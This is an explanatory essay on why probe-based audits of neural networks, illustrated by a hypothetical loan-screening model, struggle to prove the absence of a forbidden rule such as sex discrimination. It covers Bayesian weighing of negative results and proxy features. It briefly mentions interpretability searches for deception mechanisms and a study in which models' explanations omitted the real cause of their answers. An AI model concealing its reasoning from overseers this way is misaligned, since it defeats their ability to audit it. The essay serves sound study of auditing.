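# Limits of probe-based audits for detecting learned constraints in neural networks

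## What a probe-based audit is and what it is asked to show

A probe-based audit checks what a neural network has learned by examining the numbers it computes internally, as well as its outputs. The auditor picks a property, such as the sex of a loan applicant, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict that property from the internal numbers. If the probe predicts well, that is evidence that those numbers contain information about the property. It is much less clear what an auditor may conclude when the probe does no better than chance.

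Auditors examine a network's internals because tests of its outputs cover only the inputs that somebody tried. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that behavioural tests can confirm that a network has a capability but not that it lacks one. They count verifying an absence among the tasks that most need internal analysis. But they also consider it an improper use of a probe to conclude from low accuracy that the network does not encode a property, so a probe alone is badly suited to verifying an absence.

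Examining a network's internals also requires access that companies are slow to grant. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated several audits while varying how much of the network the auditor could see. More queries and a larger probe helped more than access to the internals when the task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups. Access to one hidden layer was crucial when the task was to tell a language model's lies from its honest replies. An auditor who only wants to know whether women get fewer loans than men can therefore work without seeing the internals. The internals may help an auditor find out whether the network turns women down because they are women, since that depends on how it reaches its decisions.

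### A network that screens loans

An imaginary bank uses a network to screen loan applications. The network receives each application as text, which includes the applicant's first name, income, debts, job history and address, and a short letter from an employer. It outputs one number, and the bank approves the loan if the number is high enough. The form has no box for sex. US law prohibits creditors from discriminating on the basis of sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, according to the Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page.

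The bank hires an auditor to find out whether the network rejects applicants because of their sex. Rejecting them for that reason is the forbidden rule, a rule the network must not have. The auditor has several thousand past applications, knows each applicant's sex from separate records, and may record anything the network computes. The network would have to use the applicant's sex to follow the forbidden rule, so sex is the constraint-violating feature, and the auditor probes for it. The auditor reasons that the network cannot reject applicants because of their sex if it does not distinguish women from men.

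### Activations, features and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Activations are the numbers in these lists while the network processes a particular input. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. Each list is often thousands of numbers long, and nobody assigns meanings to the numbers.

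A feature is a property of the input, or of the situation it describes, that the activations carry information about. The applicant's income is presumably one, and sex may be another. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the network's behaviour. An auditor has to find out whether that effect exists, so the looser definition, which doesn't assume it, is safer for audits.

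A linear probe gives each application a score by weighting the activations and adding them up:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number added to every score. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. With three activations, h = (0.2, 1.5, −0.7), weights w = (0.1, 2.0, −1.0) and b = −1.5, the score is 0.02 + 3.0 + 0.7 − 1.5 = 2.22. Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts that score into a probability, here about 0.90 that the applicant is a woman. It then adjusts w and b over many labelled applications until women tend to get high probabilities and men low ones. Training the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced these classifiers as "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and found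 that classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

A layer may well have more activations than the auditor has applications. Some choice of probe weights will then almost always split the training set perfectly, even with shuffled labels. The auditor therefore trains the probe on some of the applications and counts only its scores on the rest.

Auditors usually summarize those scores with the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three held-out women score 2.2, 0.4 and −0.3, and three men score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.1. The woman has the higher score in seven of the nine possible woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Accuracy is easier to misread. If 80% of the applicants are men, a probe that labels every applicant a man has 80% accuracy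 but an AUC of 0.5. A result is negative if the AUC falls within the range expected when the feature is absent, and on a small held-out set that range can extend some way above 0.5.

### Constraints a network should have and rules it must not have

A learned constraint is any rule a network learns in training that restricts its output, whether or not anyone wrote the rule down. The forbidden rule would be one, and a network trained on decades of a bank's decisions could learn it from the pattern of refusals even if no one at the bank had ever stated it.

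Other learned constraints are trained in deliberately. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a language model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and the share of dishes free of all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal also trained probes to predict, from the activations just before the recipe began, which of the five ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. However, heavy cream was missing from 94% of the recipes behind the probe's labels and garlic from only 19%, so guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient is right 77.4% of the time without using any activations. The garlic figure is oddly low for a model that has learned to leave garlic out. Most dishes contain no heavy cream anyway, and Agarwal acknowledges that the probe's small advantage over this baseline may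 reflect which dishes call for which ingredients rather than the ban.

An auditor can thus probe for a wanted constraint as well as a forbidden one, but people interpret a null result differently in the two cases. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports a search for internal features dedicated to marking breaches of grammatical constraints, using a tool that splits activations into many candidate features. No features met all the criteria across the grammatical phenomena tested. The paper suggests that the scoring method may have missed the features, the tool may have merged them into others, or they may have been spread over several layers. All three explanations attribute the null result to the search, which is natural when the network ought to have the constraint. When an audit of the loan network finds no trace of sex, the bank has the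 result it hoped for, and nobody involved has much reason to look for a fault in the probe.

### Carrying a feature, using it and following a rule

Audits tend to conflate three claims about a network: that it carries a feature, that it uses the feature, and that it follows a rule stated in terms of the feature. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives definitions that help distinguish the first two.

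Activations carry sex if they share statistical information with it, meaning that knowing the activations would improve a guess about the applicant's sex at least a little. Activations can meet this definition even if a given family of probes can't recover the property from them, as Su and Zhang prove with a small example. Let the property be a number M, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and let the activation be M². An activation of 4 narrows M down to 2 or −2 but leaves its sign unknown. Since the two signs are equally likely, no function of M² predicts M with a smaller average squared error than guessing zero every time.

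A layer can easily carry information in this loose sense. The loan network takes in first names, so its earliest layer almost inevitably carries information about sex. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes carrying information from having it in a usable format. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple readout could recover it only after much more processing. The loan auditor is interested in the narrower claim that sex is present in a form the later layers could act on.

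A network uses a feature if changing the feature, with all else fixed, changes the network's output. A network can carry a feature without using it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small language model that answered YES on all 1,200 trials of a balanced yes-or-no test and so scored 50%. A probe on the same model's activations told the two kinds of trial apart with an AUC of 0.964, so the model carried the right answer but did not use it in its replies.

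The claim that a network follows the forbidden rule is more specific than the claim that it uses the forbidden feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a component matters to a behaviour from showing what job it does there. Suppose the employer's letter mentions two people and says that "she" has been promoted. The loan network may need the applicant's sex to determine who was promoted. Changing the applicant's sex would then change some decisions, even though the network uses that feature to interpret the letter rather than to reject women.

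A model's activations can differ between groups even when its approval rates are almost the same. In a study close to the loan example, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one name in each pair was typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the White-named ones, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew with each layer up to the second-to-last. The decision changed with the name in 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the White name and 10 the Black one. This looks like some dependence on names without a rule against either group. The internal difference could also affect decisions. When the researchers added a magnified copy of it to the middle layers, nearly all the approvals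 they tested for White-named applicants turned into rejections.

### From "nothing found" to "the network lacks the rule"

Now suppose that the auditor's probe for sex comes back at an AUC of 0.52. The bank would like to announce that its network does not reject people because of their sex. Between the number and the announcement lie four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. This score is at chance.
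2. This kind of probe can read no signal here.
3. The network carries no such feature.
4. The network lacks the rule.

A score at chance may reflect the test more than the activations. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe an auditor who probes the same language model for gender three times. The AUC is 1.0 on matched sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". It falls to 0.70 on ordinary text, where about 70% of sentences give no hint of anyone's gender, and to 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance, on a hundred sentences with even fewer hints. Su and Zhang met a similar limit when they audited a benchmark for recognising what drones are about to do. Their test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the 0.08 they observed did not rule out a moderate signal.

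Even a large, well-chosen test covers only the kind of probe the auditor used, at the layer and token where the auditor used it. The signal may be at another layer or token, take a form that no weighted sum can detect, or appear only on applications unlike any in the sample. Yet people commonly treat a low score as evidence that the property is absent, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a probe can certify the absence of a distinction only if it preserves all the information in the activations it reads.

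The step from "carries no such feature" to "lacks the rule" is the strongest of the three. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) bases it on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing cannot add information about a property that was missing from the input. If information about sex is absent from everything used to compute the decision, the decision cannot depend on sex. The choice of feature can still be wrong, because a permitted property such as a postcode can stand in for the forbidden one. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) found that gender information leaked into credit models through permitted features, even though the models passed three standard fairness measures.

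### From a high score to "the network has the rule"

Had the AUC been 0.95, a critic of the bank might want to announce that the network discriminates. That takes four claims as well:

1. This score is well above chance.
2. The network carries the applicant's sex.
3. The network uses the applicant's sex in its decision.
4. The network rejects applicants because of their sex.

The early steps are easier to establish. A high score on held-out applications is hard to get by luck, but the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with sex in the sample. If most of the nurses in the sample are women, a probe that detects nurses will predict sex fairly well. A very flexible probe can also compute the property from separate pieces of information that the network never combined.

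Most of the doubt is about whether a network uses the information its activations carry. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this and found that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property even from models that had no way of using it for their task. To show use, the auditor has to intervene, for instance by ablation, which means deleting part of the activations while the network runs and checking whether its decisions change.

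Even then, a changed decision does not reveal the rule behind it. Hu and colleagues cite a neuroscience case in which silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their song at once, but birds that lose the region permanently soon sing again. The sudden silencing had stopped the song by disrupting other regions downstream. Deleting the sex signal from the loan network could likewise disrupt later layers in ways that have little to do with how it treats women. The auditor would still have to show which applicants' decisions changed, in which direction, and whether the forbidden rule predicts that pattern better than some innocent use of the same feature.

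## What a positive and a negative result are each worth

An auditor can show that the loan network carries an applicant's sex by finding one place where a probe can read it, but showing that the network doesn't carry it means ruling out every place, every form the signal could take and every kind of application. Suppose the network has 40 layers and a typical application has 600 tokens. The network then computes 24,000 lists of activations per application, and an auditor who probes the last token at one layer examines only one. The network may also split the signal between lists, so that it can't be recovered from any single list.

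The auditor can skip lists that don't affect the decision, but still has to rule out every form of signal in the others.

Probing more places also makes a false positive more likely. Suppose each probe has a 5% chance of a misleadingly high score when there is nothing to find. If the scores were independent, an auditor who probed every layer of a 40-layer network with no information about sex would get at least one such score 87% of the time. A positive result in one place is enough only if it holds up after correcting for the number of places probed.

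### Why equal probe outputs prove little

Mahran gives a short proof of the asymmetry, as Corollary 16 of a theory about what evaluators can certify. In the proof, φ(s) denotes the activations that the network computes on input s, and p is the probe, which turns activations into an output. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, then φ(s₁) and φ(s₂) must differ, because a fixed function can't return two values for the same argument. But equal outputs prove equal activations only if the probe never gives two different sets of activations the same output.

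A linear probe discards nearly all the information in the activations it reads. The earlier example probe, with weights (0.1, 2.0, −1.0), gives the activations (0.2, 1.5, −0.7) a score of 2.22. It gives (0.2, 1.0, −1.7) the same score, because the fall in the second activation lowers the score by 1.0 and the fall in the third raises it by 1.0. A probe that reads 4,000 activations reduces them to one number, so a vast range of different activations share each score.

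According to Mahran, a failed search doesn't show that a model lacks a feature, because a probe can only set a lower bound on what the model represents. A better probe can reveal more of the distinctions the network makes, but it can't show that it has found them all if it loses any information.

The positive half of the corollary is weaker than it may sound, though. Any two loan applications differ in dozens of ways, and unequal scores show only that the network's activations differ somehow. To tie the difference to sex, the auditor needs many labelled applications, or pairs identical except for the name. The corollary also treats a distinction as either present or absent, whereas real discrimination is noisy and graded, as Mahran acknowledges. An auditor who gets an AUC of 0.52 needs probabilities to decide how far to change their mind.

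### How far each result should move the auditor

An audit's sensitivity is the probability that it reports the rule when the network has it. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports the rule when the network lacks it. The auditor also needs a prior, which is the probability they gave the rule before the audit. To update on the result using Bayes' theorem, the auditor converts the prior into odds and multiplies them by a ratio calculated from the sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

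after a negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

after a positive result: sensitivity / false-alarm rate

If an audit's sensitivity is higher than its false-alarm rate, the ratio for a negative result is below 1, so finding nothing is some evidence that the rule is absent. The lower the ratio, the stronger that evidence.

Imagine 1,000 networks like the bank's, of which 100 have the forbidden rule, so the prior is 10%. An audit with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 5% reports the rule in 90 of those 100 networks and, wrongly, in 45 of the other 900. It finds nothing in 865 networks, 10 of which have the rule, so a negative result leaves a probability of 1.2%. It flags 135 networks, and 90 of them have the rule, which is 67%. The same calculation with lower sensitivities gives:

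| Sensitivity | Negative result multiplies the odds by | Probability of the rule after a negative | Positive result multiplies the odds by | Probability of the rule after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.2% | 18 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 5.5% | 10 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5% | 2 | 18% |

With a sensitivity of 0.1, a clean audit lowers the probability that the rule is present from 10% to 9.5%, so the bank learns almost nothing. A positive result from the same audit is rare, but it nearly doubles the original 10%.

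Lowering an audit's false-alarm rate strengthens its positive results much more than its negative ones. If the audit with a sensitivity of 0.5 had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, the probability that the network had learned the rule would be 92% instead of 53% after a positive result, and 5.3% instead of 5.5% after a negative one. Auditors can therefore make positive results convincing by being strict about what counts as one. Negative results are convincing only if the audit misses very little, which is harder to demonstrate because it depends on all the ways a network might have learned the rule. Auditors can estimate sensitivity by planting the rule in networks themselves, but only for the versions they think to plant.

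A false-alarm rate of 5% is optimistic for an audit that uses only a probe. Most networks that read first names will encode the applicant's sex, whether or not it affects their decisions. Suppose a probe-only audit flags 95% of the networks that have the rule and 80% of those that lack it. A positive result then raises the probability of the rule from 10% to only 12%, while a negative result lowers it to 2.7%. This reverses the usual asymmetry, because the probe will find sex in most networks and a negative result would be surprising. An auditor who got a negative result should probably suspect the probe first. To get a false-alarm rate near 5%, the audit also has to check whether the network uses the feature.

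The prior matters as much as the audit. If the bank trained its network on the decisions of loan officers known to turn women away, the auditor might start with a 50% probability that the network has the rule. A negative result from the best audit in the table would lower that to 9.5%, about the same as a negative result from the worst audit when the prior is 10%. If only 1% of networks have the rule, a positive result from the best audit raises the probability to just 15%, so most positive results are false.

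### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often quote this slogan against anyone who draws comfort from a failed search. Read literally, it conflicts with the calculation above. The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined it using the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. In one of his examples, finding a fossil intermediate in form between two living species may be evidence that they share an ancestor. If so, failing to find one after looking must be evidence against a shared ancestor, because if a shared ancestor makes a find more probable, it also makes a failure less probable.

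However, failing to find something can be extremely weak evidence. Suppose the chance of finding such a fossil is 2% if the species share an ancestor and 1% if they don't. Finding one doubles the odds of a shared ancestor, whereas failing to find one lowers them by only about 1%. The slogan is therefore right for practical purposes about fossils like these, even though it's wrong in principle.

One can also defend the slogan by defining "evidence" more strictly. Objective evidence against a hypothesis would then require probabilities that are more than personal guesses, so a person may have reasons to doubt the hypothesis without having such evidence. This seems to describe an audit whose sensitivity nobody has measured. The auditor may be right to feel somewhat reassured, but has no number to show anyone else.

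Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to doctors calling a trial "negative" when it had found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. One of their examples compared a drug, octreotide, with injections into the affected veins for patients with internal bleeding. The researchers had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With that many patients, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers thought worthwhile.

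By convention, a test also comes out significant 5% of the time when there is no difference. The sensitivity therefore equalled the false-alarm rate, and the ratio for a negative result was 0.95/0.95 = 1. The result should not have changed anyone's opinion, so the slogan is exactly true of this trial. The researchers nonetheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

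Altman and Bland's other main example shows how much less a negative result can be worth than a positive one. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but pooling the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors had been slow to appreciate the treatment's value because most of the individual trials seemed to have found no effect.

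A rough calculation suggests that they could have done better just by counting. If five trials in 24 detected a real effect, the sensitivity of a typical trial was about 0.21. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, each significant trial multiplies the odds of a real effect by about 4.2 and each non-significant one multiplies them by about 0.83, so it takes nearly eight non-significant trials to cancel one significant trial. Together, the 24 trials multiply the odds by about 39 in favour of the drugs. This overstates the evidence for the drugs a little, because the sensitivity is estimated from the same results it is then used to weigh. The calculation also treats trials of different sizes alike. Even so, a reader who concluded from 19 "negative" trials out of 24 that the drugs probably didn't work was giving those trials far too much weight.

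Statisticians usually recommend reporting how large an effect the data still allow. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), Altman and Bland criticise a trial's conclusion that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections, because the confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that an ordinary significance test can only count against the hypothesis of no effect. Supporting that hypothesis requires a different method, such as an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand what size of effect would matter and then check whether the data exclude effects that large. Bayes factors and likelihood ratios compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", much like the ratios in the table.

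For the loan audit, this means deciding, before looking at the AUC, how strong a signal would have to be to matter. An AUC of 0.52 with an interval reaching up to 0.60 is a different finding from one with an interval that stops at 0.53, and calling both "chance" hides the difference.

### A signal that more data would not have revealed

The trials in those examples would have worked with more patients, but some instruments miss a signal however much data they collect. For example, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared two ways of reading the parts of a macaque's brain that respond to faces. Functional MRI measures activity in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many neurons, while electrodes record neurons one at a time. Researchers can train a classifier on either kind of data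 to work out what the animal is looking at, which is very close to what an auditor does with a probe.

*Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, by Neuroskeptic, describes a study in which monkeys looked at pictures of five men, each from five angles. The researchers scanned five monkeys and implanted electrodes in four, with one animal in both groups. Using the scans, a classifier could identify with high accuracy which way a face was turned in every face-selective patch of the brain, but it could not identify the man. Yet populations of single neurons in the patches nearest the front carried the man's identity very strongly. The mismatch was most striking in a patch where the neurons carried both kinds of information but the classifier could recover only the angle from the scans.

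Dubois and colleagues think the reason is how the neurons are arranged. Neurons that prefer the same viewpoint tend to sit together, while those that prefer the same person are scattered. In a block of four neurons, for example, two might fire ten times a second for one man and twice for another, and the other two might do the opposite. The block's average is then six whichever man appears, although any one of the neurons would be enough to tell the men apart. More scans would not help, because the averaging removes the difference between the two faces (in Mahran's terms, it merges them) before the classifier receives the data.

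The comparison is imperfect because it is mostly between different animals, and it only partly applies to neural networks. A probe can read each activation individually, and auditors don't have to average them. But auditors who average activations over all the tokens in an application, to get one list of values per applicant, may be doing something similar. If a signal points one way at some tokens and the opposite way at others, the average can lose it.

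The warning about calibration carries over more fully. The scanner and the classifier worked very well for viewpoint, and a researcher could easily have taken that success as proof that a failure to find identity was informative. Likewise, a probe that decodes income from the loan network very accurately shows that the auditor's software works, but it is only weak evidence that the same kind of probe would have detected sex.

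### Whether graded confidence is enough

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in May 2025 that the difficulty of proving a negative is one of the main reasons not to expect very reliable safety guarantees from studying a network's internals. Researchers may find a mechanism for deceiving people, but if they don't, it is hard to know whether they missed one. Nanda sees no obvious answer to how much of the network they would need to understand to rule it out, whether 90%, 99% or 99.99%. The mechanism could be in whatever part remains unexplained.

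One reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a network could run a copy built only from the part they understood, so they would no longer need to prove that the rest was harmless. This would work in principle, but explanations that complete were far out of reach when Nanda wrote, and an explanation can include quantities that nobody has really interpreted.

A more practical reply is to give up on proof. If an auditor starts with a prior of 10% and the probe has a sensitivity of 0.9, a negative result lowers the probability to about 1%. That may be enough for a bank deciding whether to spend more on the investigation. Nanda largely accepts this, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours claims to be a convert to probes and recommends using several methods that each add some confidence.

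The table shows roughly what such a portfolio could achieve. Five negative audits, each with a sensitivity of only 0.5, would lower the probability from 10% to 0.4% if their misses were independent. If the five always gave the same answer, four would add nothing and the probability would fall only to 5.5%. Five linear probes trained on the same applications are likely to be much closer to the second case, because if one weighted sum can't detect a signal, the others usually can't either.

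Whether graded confidence is enough also depends on the stakes. Nanda has suggested that "highly reliable" would roughly mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. For a single negative audit to lower the probability of a forbidden rule from 10% to 0.1%, the audit would need a sensitivity of about 0.991. Nanda would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models and unfamiliar inputs. Graded confidence is probably enough for an ordinary lender, but it seems much less adequate for a system that could do irreversible harm.

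### When a failed test supports only "not established"

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) is stricter about what researchers may write down. Its experiments tested whether a language model, when explaining its answer, draws again on whatever caused that answer. Each question came with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert.

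In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the computation that produced the answer into the computation that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's predictions for the start of the explanation by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option shifted them by 0.189, so the effect apparently did not depend on what the expert had said.

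Eftekharizadeh set the rule for interpreting such results in advance and deliberately made it asymmetric. A positive result counts only if it beats a control from which the researcher has removed the variable in question, and even then it needs further checks. A negative result supports only the conclusion "not established", since it means that one intervention, at one place and one strength, produced no evidence. The influence might run through other components or take a nonlinear form that the test could not detect. If several different tests fail, that bears on the evidence for the claim but still doesn't show that the model lacks the connection.

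Reporting a negative result as "not established" is a sensible default for a written report, particularly when nobody knows the sensitivity, but it is too strict as a guide to belief. In the copying experiment, for example, Eftekharizadeh estimates that the result is compatible with a specific effect, in either direction, of up to about 2% of the effect of changing the expert's sentence by itself. A large effect by that route is therefore unlikely, which a reader would not learn from "not established".

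The rule is better justified for routes that nobody tested. Suppose the loan auditor's probe would catch 95% of networks in which the forbidden rule relies on a linear signal at the probed layer. Suppose also that the auditor sees a 60% chance that the forbidden rule, if the network has it, takes that form. In the remaining cases, the audit detects it no more often than its false-alarm rate of 5%. The overall sensitivity is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and a negative result lowers the probability that the network has the forbidden rule from 10% to 4.6%. Even if the auditor collected enough applications that the probe never missed a linear signal, the probability would fall only to 4.3%. To lower it much further, the auditor has to test other routes or find a reason to think the forbidden rule would not take them. The 60% is itself a judgement, which the probe's score on the loan network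 does not test.

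## Stating the forbidden rule so that a probe can test for it

A probe learns to predict whatever the auditor labels, so the auditor first has to decide what to label. The auditor can't label individual applications with the forbidden rule itself, because "the network rejects applicants because of their sex" describes how the network treats applications in general and isn't true or false of each one. The natural substitute is the applicant's sex, which the network would seem to need in order to follow the rule. But that choice relies on a guess about how the network works, and the guess may be wrong. If the network discriminates using some other feature, the probe may find nothing and the audit misses the rule. The probe raises a false alarm if the network encodes sex but doesn't use it against any applicant.

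### A board that the first linear probes could not read

A network that predicts moves in the board game Othello shows how a label can cause a misleading negative. Players take turns placing black or white discs, and a line of discs trapped between two of the opponent's discs changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves. The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board, yet the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

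To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% for the same probes on an untrained network. More flexible, nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that any internal representation of the board did not have a simple linear form.

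A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%.

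The label mattered so much because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from separate signals for whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when s × t = 1. Suppose the activations carry s and t separately, and a linear probe gives each disc the score a·s + c·t + b. The two situations in which a disc is black score a + c + b and −a − c + b, and the two in which it is white score a − c + b and −a + c + b. Both pairs average b, so no choice of a, c and b can put both black situations above both white ones. The network has little need for the colours themselves, since a move is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever their colour.

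Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network used the directions they had found. When they pushed the activations in the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors measured against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without this change.

Later work makes the first linear result look even less informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how accurately one could label the squares by remembering who placed each disc and ignoring later colour changes. This shortcut gets 80% right, more than the linear black-or-white probe's 74% in the same analysis, so the probe's score was no evidence that the network tracked the flips. For "mine" and "yours", the shortcut gets 81% and the probe 99%. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess-playing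 networks also succeed for "mine" and "yours" but fail for "white" and "black".

Two other papers examined how the Othello network stores the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports deleting the directions that a 99.4% accurate probe used at one layer, then training a new probe there. The new probe reached only 33% accuracy, which suggests that the layer held no second linear copy of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and finds a common structure behind probes that had looked separate.

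Suppose the bank's old loan officers distrusted anyone whose job was unusual for their sex, such as female builders and male nurses. The layer the auditor probes might encode only whether an applicant's sex is typical for the job. If unusual jobs were equally common among women and men, a probe for sex would then score at chance, even though changing an applicant's sex would change some decisions.

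### Rules that work through proxies

A network can also discriminate without representing sex, by relying on permitted properties that correlate with it. Whether this breaks the forbidden rule depends partly on the law. Sharma (2026), who works for the lender Upstart, explains in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that US antidiscrimination law recognises two theories of harm. Disparate impact generally means that outcomes differ between groups, which an auditor can measure from approval rates. Disparate treatment generally means deciding on the basis of demographic information or proxies for it. An auditor who labels only sex may therefore miss part of what the bank has to avoid.

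Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested language models with and without stating race directly. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants and asked five models what interest rate to offer each one, first as a Black applicant and then as a white one. With full financial details, the average rate was 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher for the Black applicant, depending on the model. They then replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students. The gap shrank to between 0.01 and 0.16 percentage points, but the offer still changed with the university for 7% to 51% of applicants.

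This comparison varies the applicant's likely religion as well as race, because nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Latter-day Saints church. However, Cook and Kazinnik also looked inside the models and found that the university activated the same layers as an explicit mention of race. If a network infers the forbidden feature from a proxy in this way, a probe for that feature has a good chance of finding it. If the network instead learns to penalise, say, career breaks directly, a probe for sex will succeed only to the extent that career breaks predict sex.

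Auditors usually look for proxies by measuring how strongly each permitted property correlates with the forbidden one. Sharma points out that this kind of average can miss a property that reveals only some members of a group. Suppose that in a group of 500 women and 500 men, 25 of the women and none of the men mention a women's professional association in their job history. As a predictor of sex, that mention has an AUC of only 0.525, because it doesn't distinguish the woman from the man in 95% of woman-man pairs. An auditor could easily dismiss this result as chance, but the mention identifies 25 women with certainty, and a network could reject all of them.

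Sharma's alternative is to look for the value, or range of values, at which the share of group members is highest, and to call the property a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how many times as common a value has to be among members as among non-members. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A flat threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for the small group, because a value would have to be about 614 times as common among its members as among non-members. However, the narrower the ranges the auditor examines, the more often one of them will contain mostly women by chance.

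An auditor whose probe has an AUC near 0.5 should still check which applications score highest, since the probe could be useless on most applications and almost perfect on a few.

Even this test considers one property at a time. Sharma distinguishes simple proxies, which are single properties, from complex ones, in which several properties together reveal the group. Part-time work, a certain profession and a gap in employment might together reveal a lot about an applicant's sex, even if each reveals little alone. Statistics also can't determine which proxies are forbidden. For example, lenders generally accept credit scores even though they differ between demographic groups. The bank and the auditor have to agree on a list of forbidden proxies before the audit, or they will argue about whether the probe found a violation.

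### A forbidden feature without a forbidden rule

Labelling sex can also make a fair network appear biased. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how three language models screened 111 résumés for an IT job, with names changed to suggest different sexes and races. They measured each model's internal sense of competence by comparing its activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those on sentences typical of beginners. This score varied with the candidate's sex and race, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. With so few résumés, the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

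In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, pushing the activations towards competence raised the hiring rate from about 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. So the model had a feature that varied with sex and could affect hiring, but it still had no visible rule against either sex. In another model, Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher competence scores than successful ones, and Fuentes and Mueller found that the model relied more on attributes such as adaptability and teamwork. An auditor who had chosen competence as the label for that model would have been testing for the wrong attribute.

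Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment has the same ambiguity. Approval rates were nearly equal for Black and White names, but the activations differed. A probe for race would probably have flagged the model, and the flag would have been a false alarm about its decisions at the time. But Tripathy and Buckmann could also train the model to be consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. A bank that plans to keep retraining its network may therefore want to know about the feature even if no rule uses it yet. Auditing for it is reasonable, provided the auditor doesn't report it as discrimination.

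### When obeying a rule leaves only a gap

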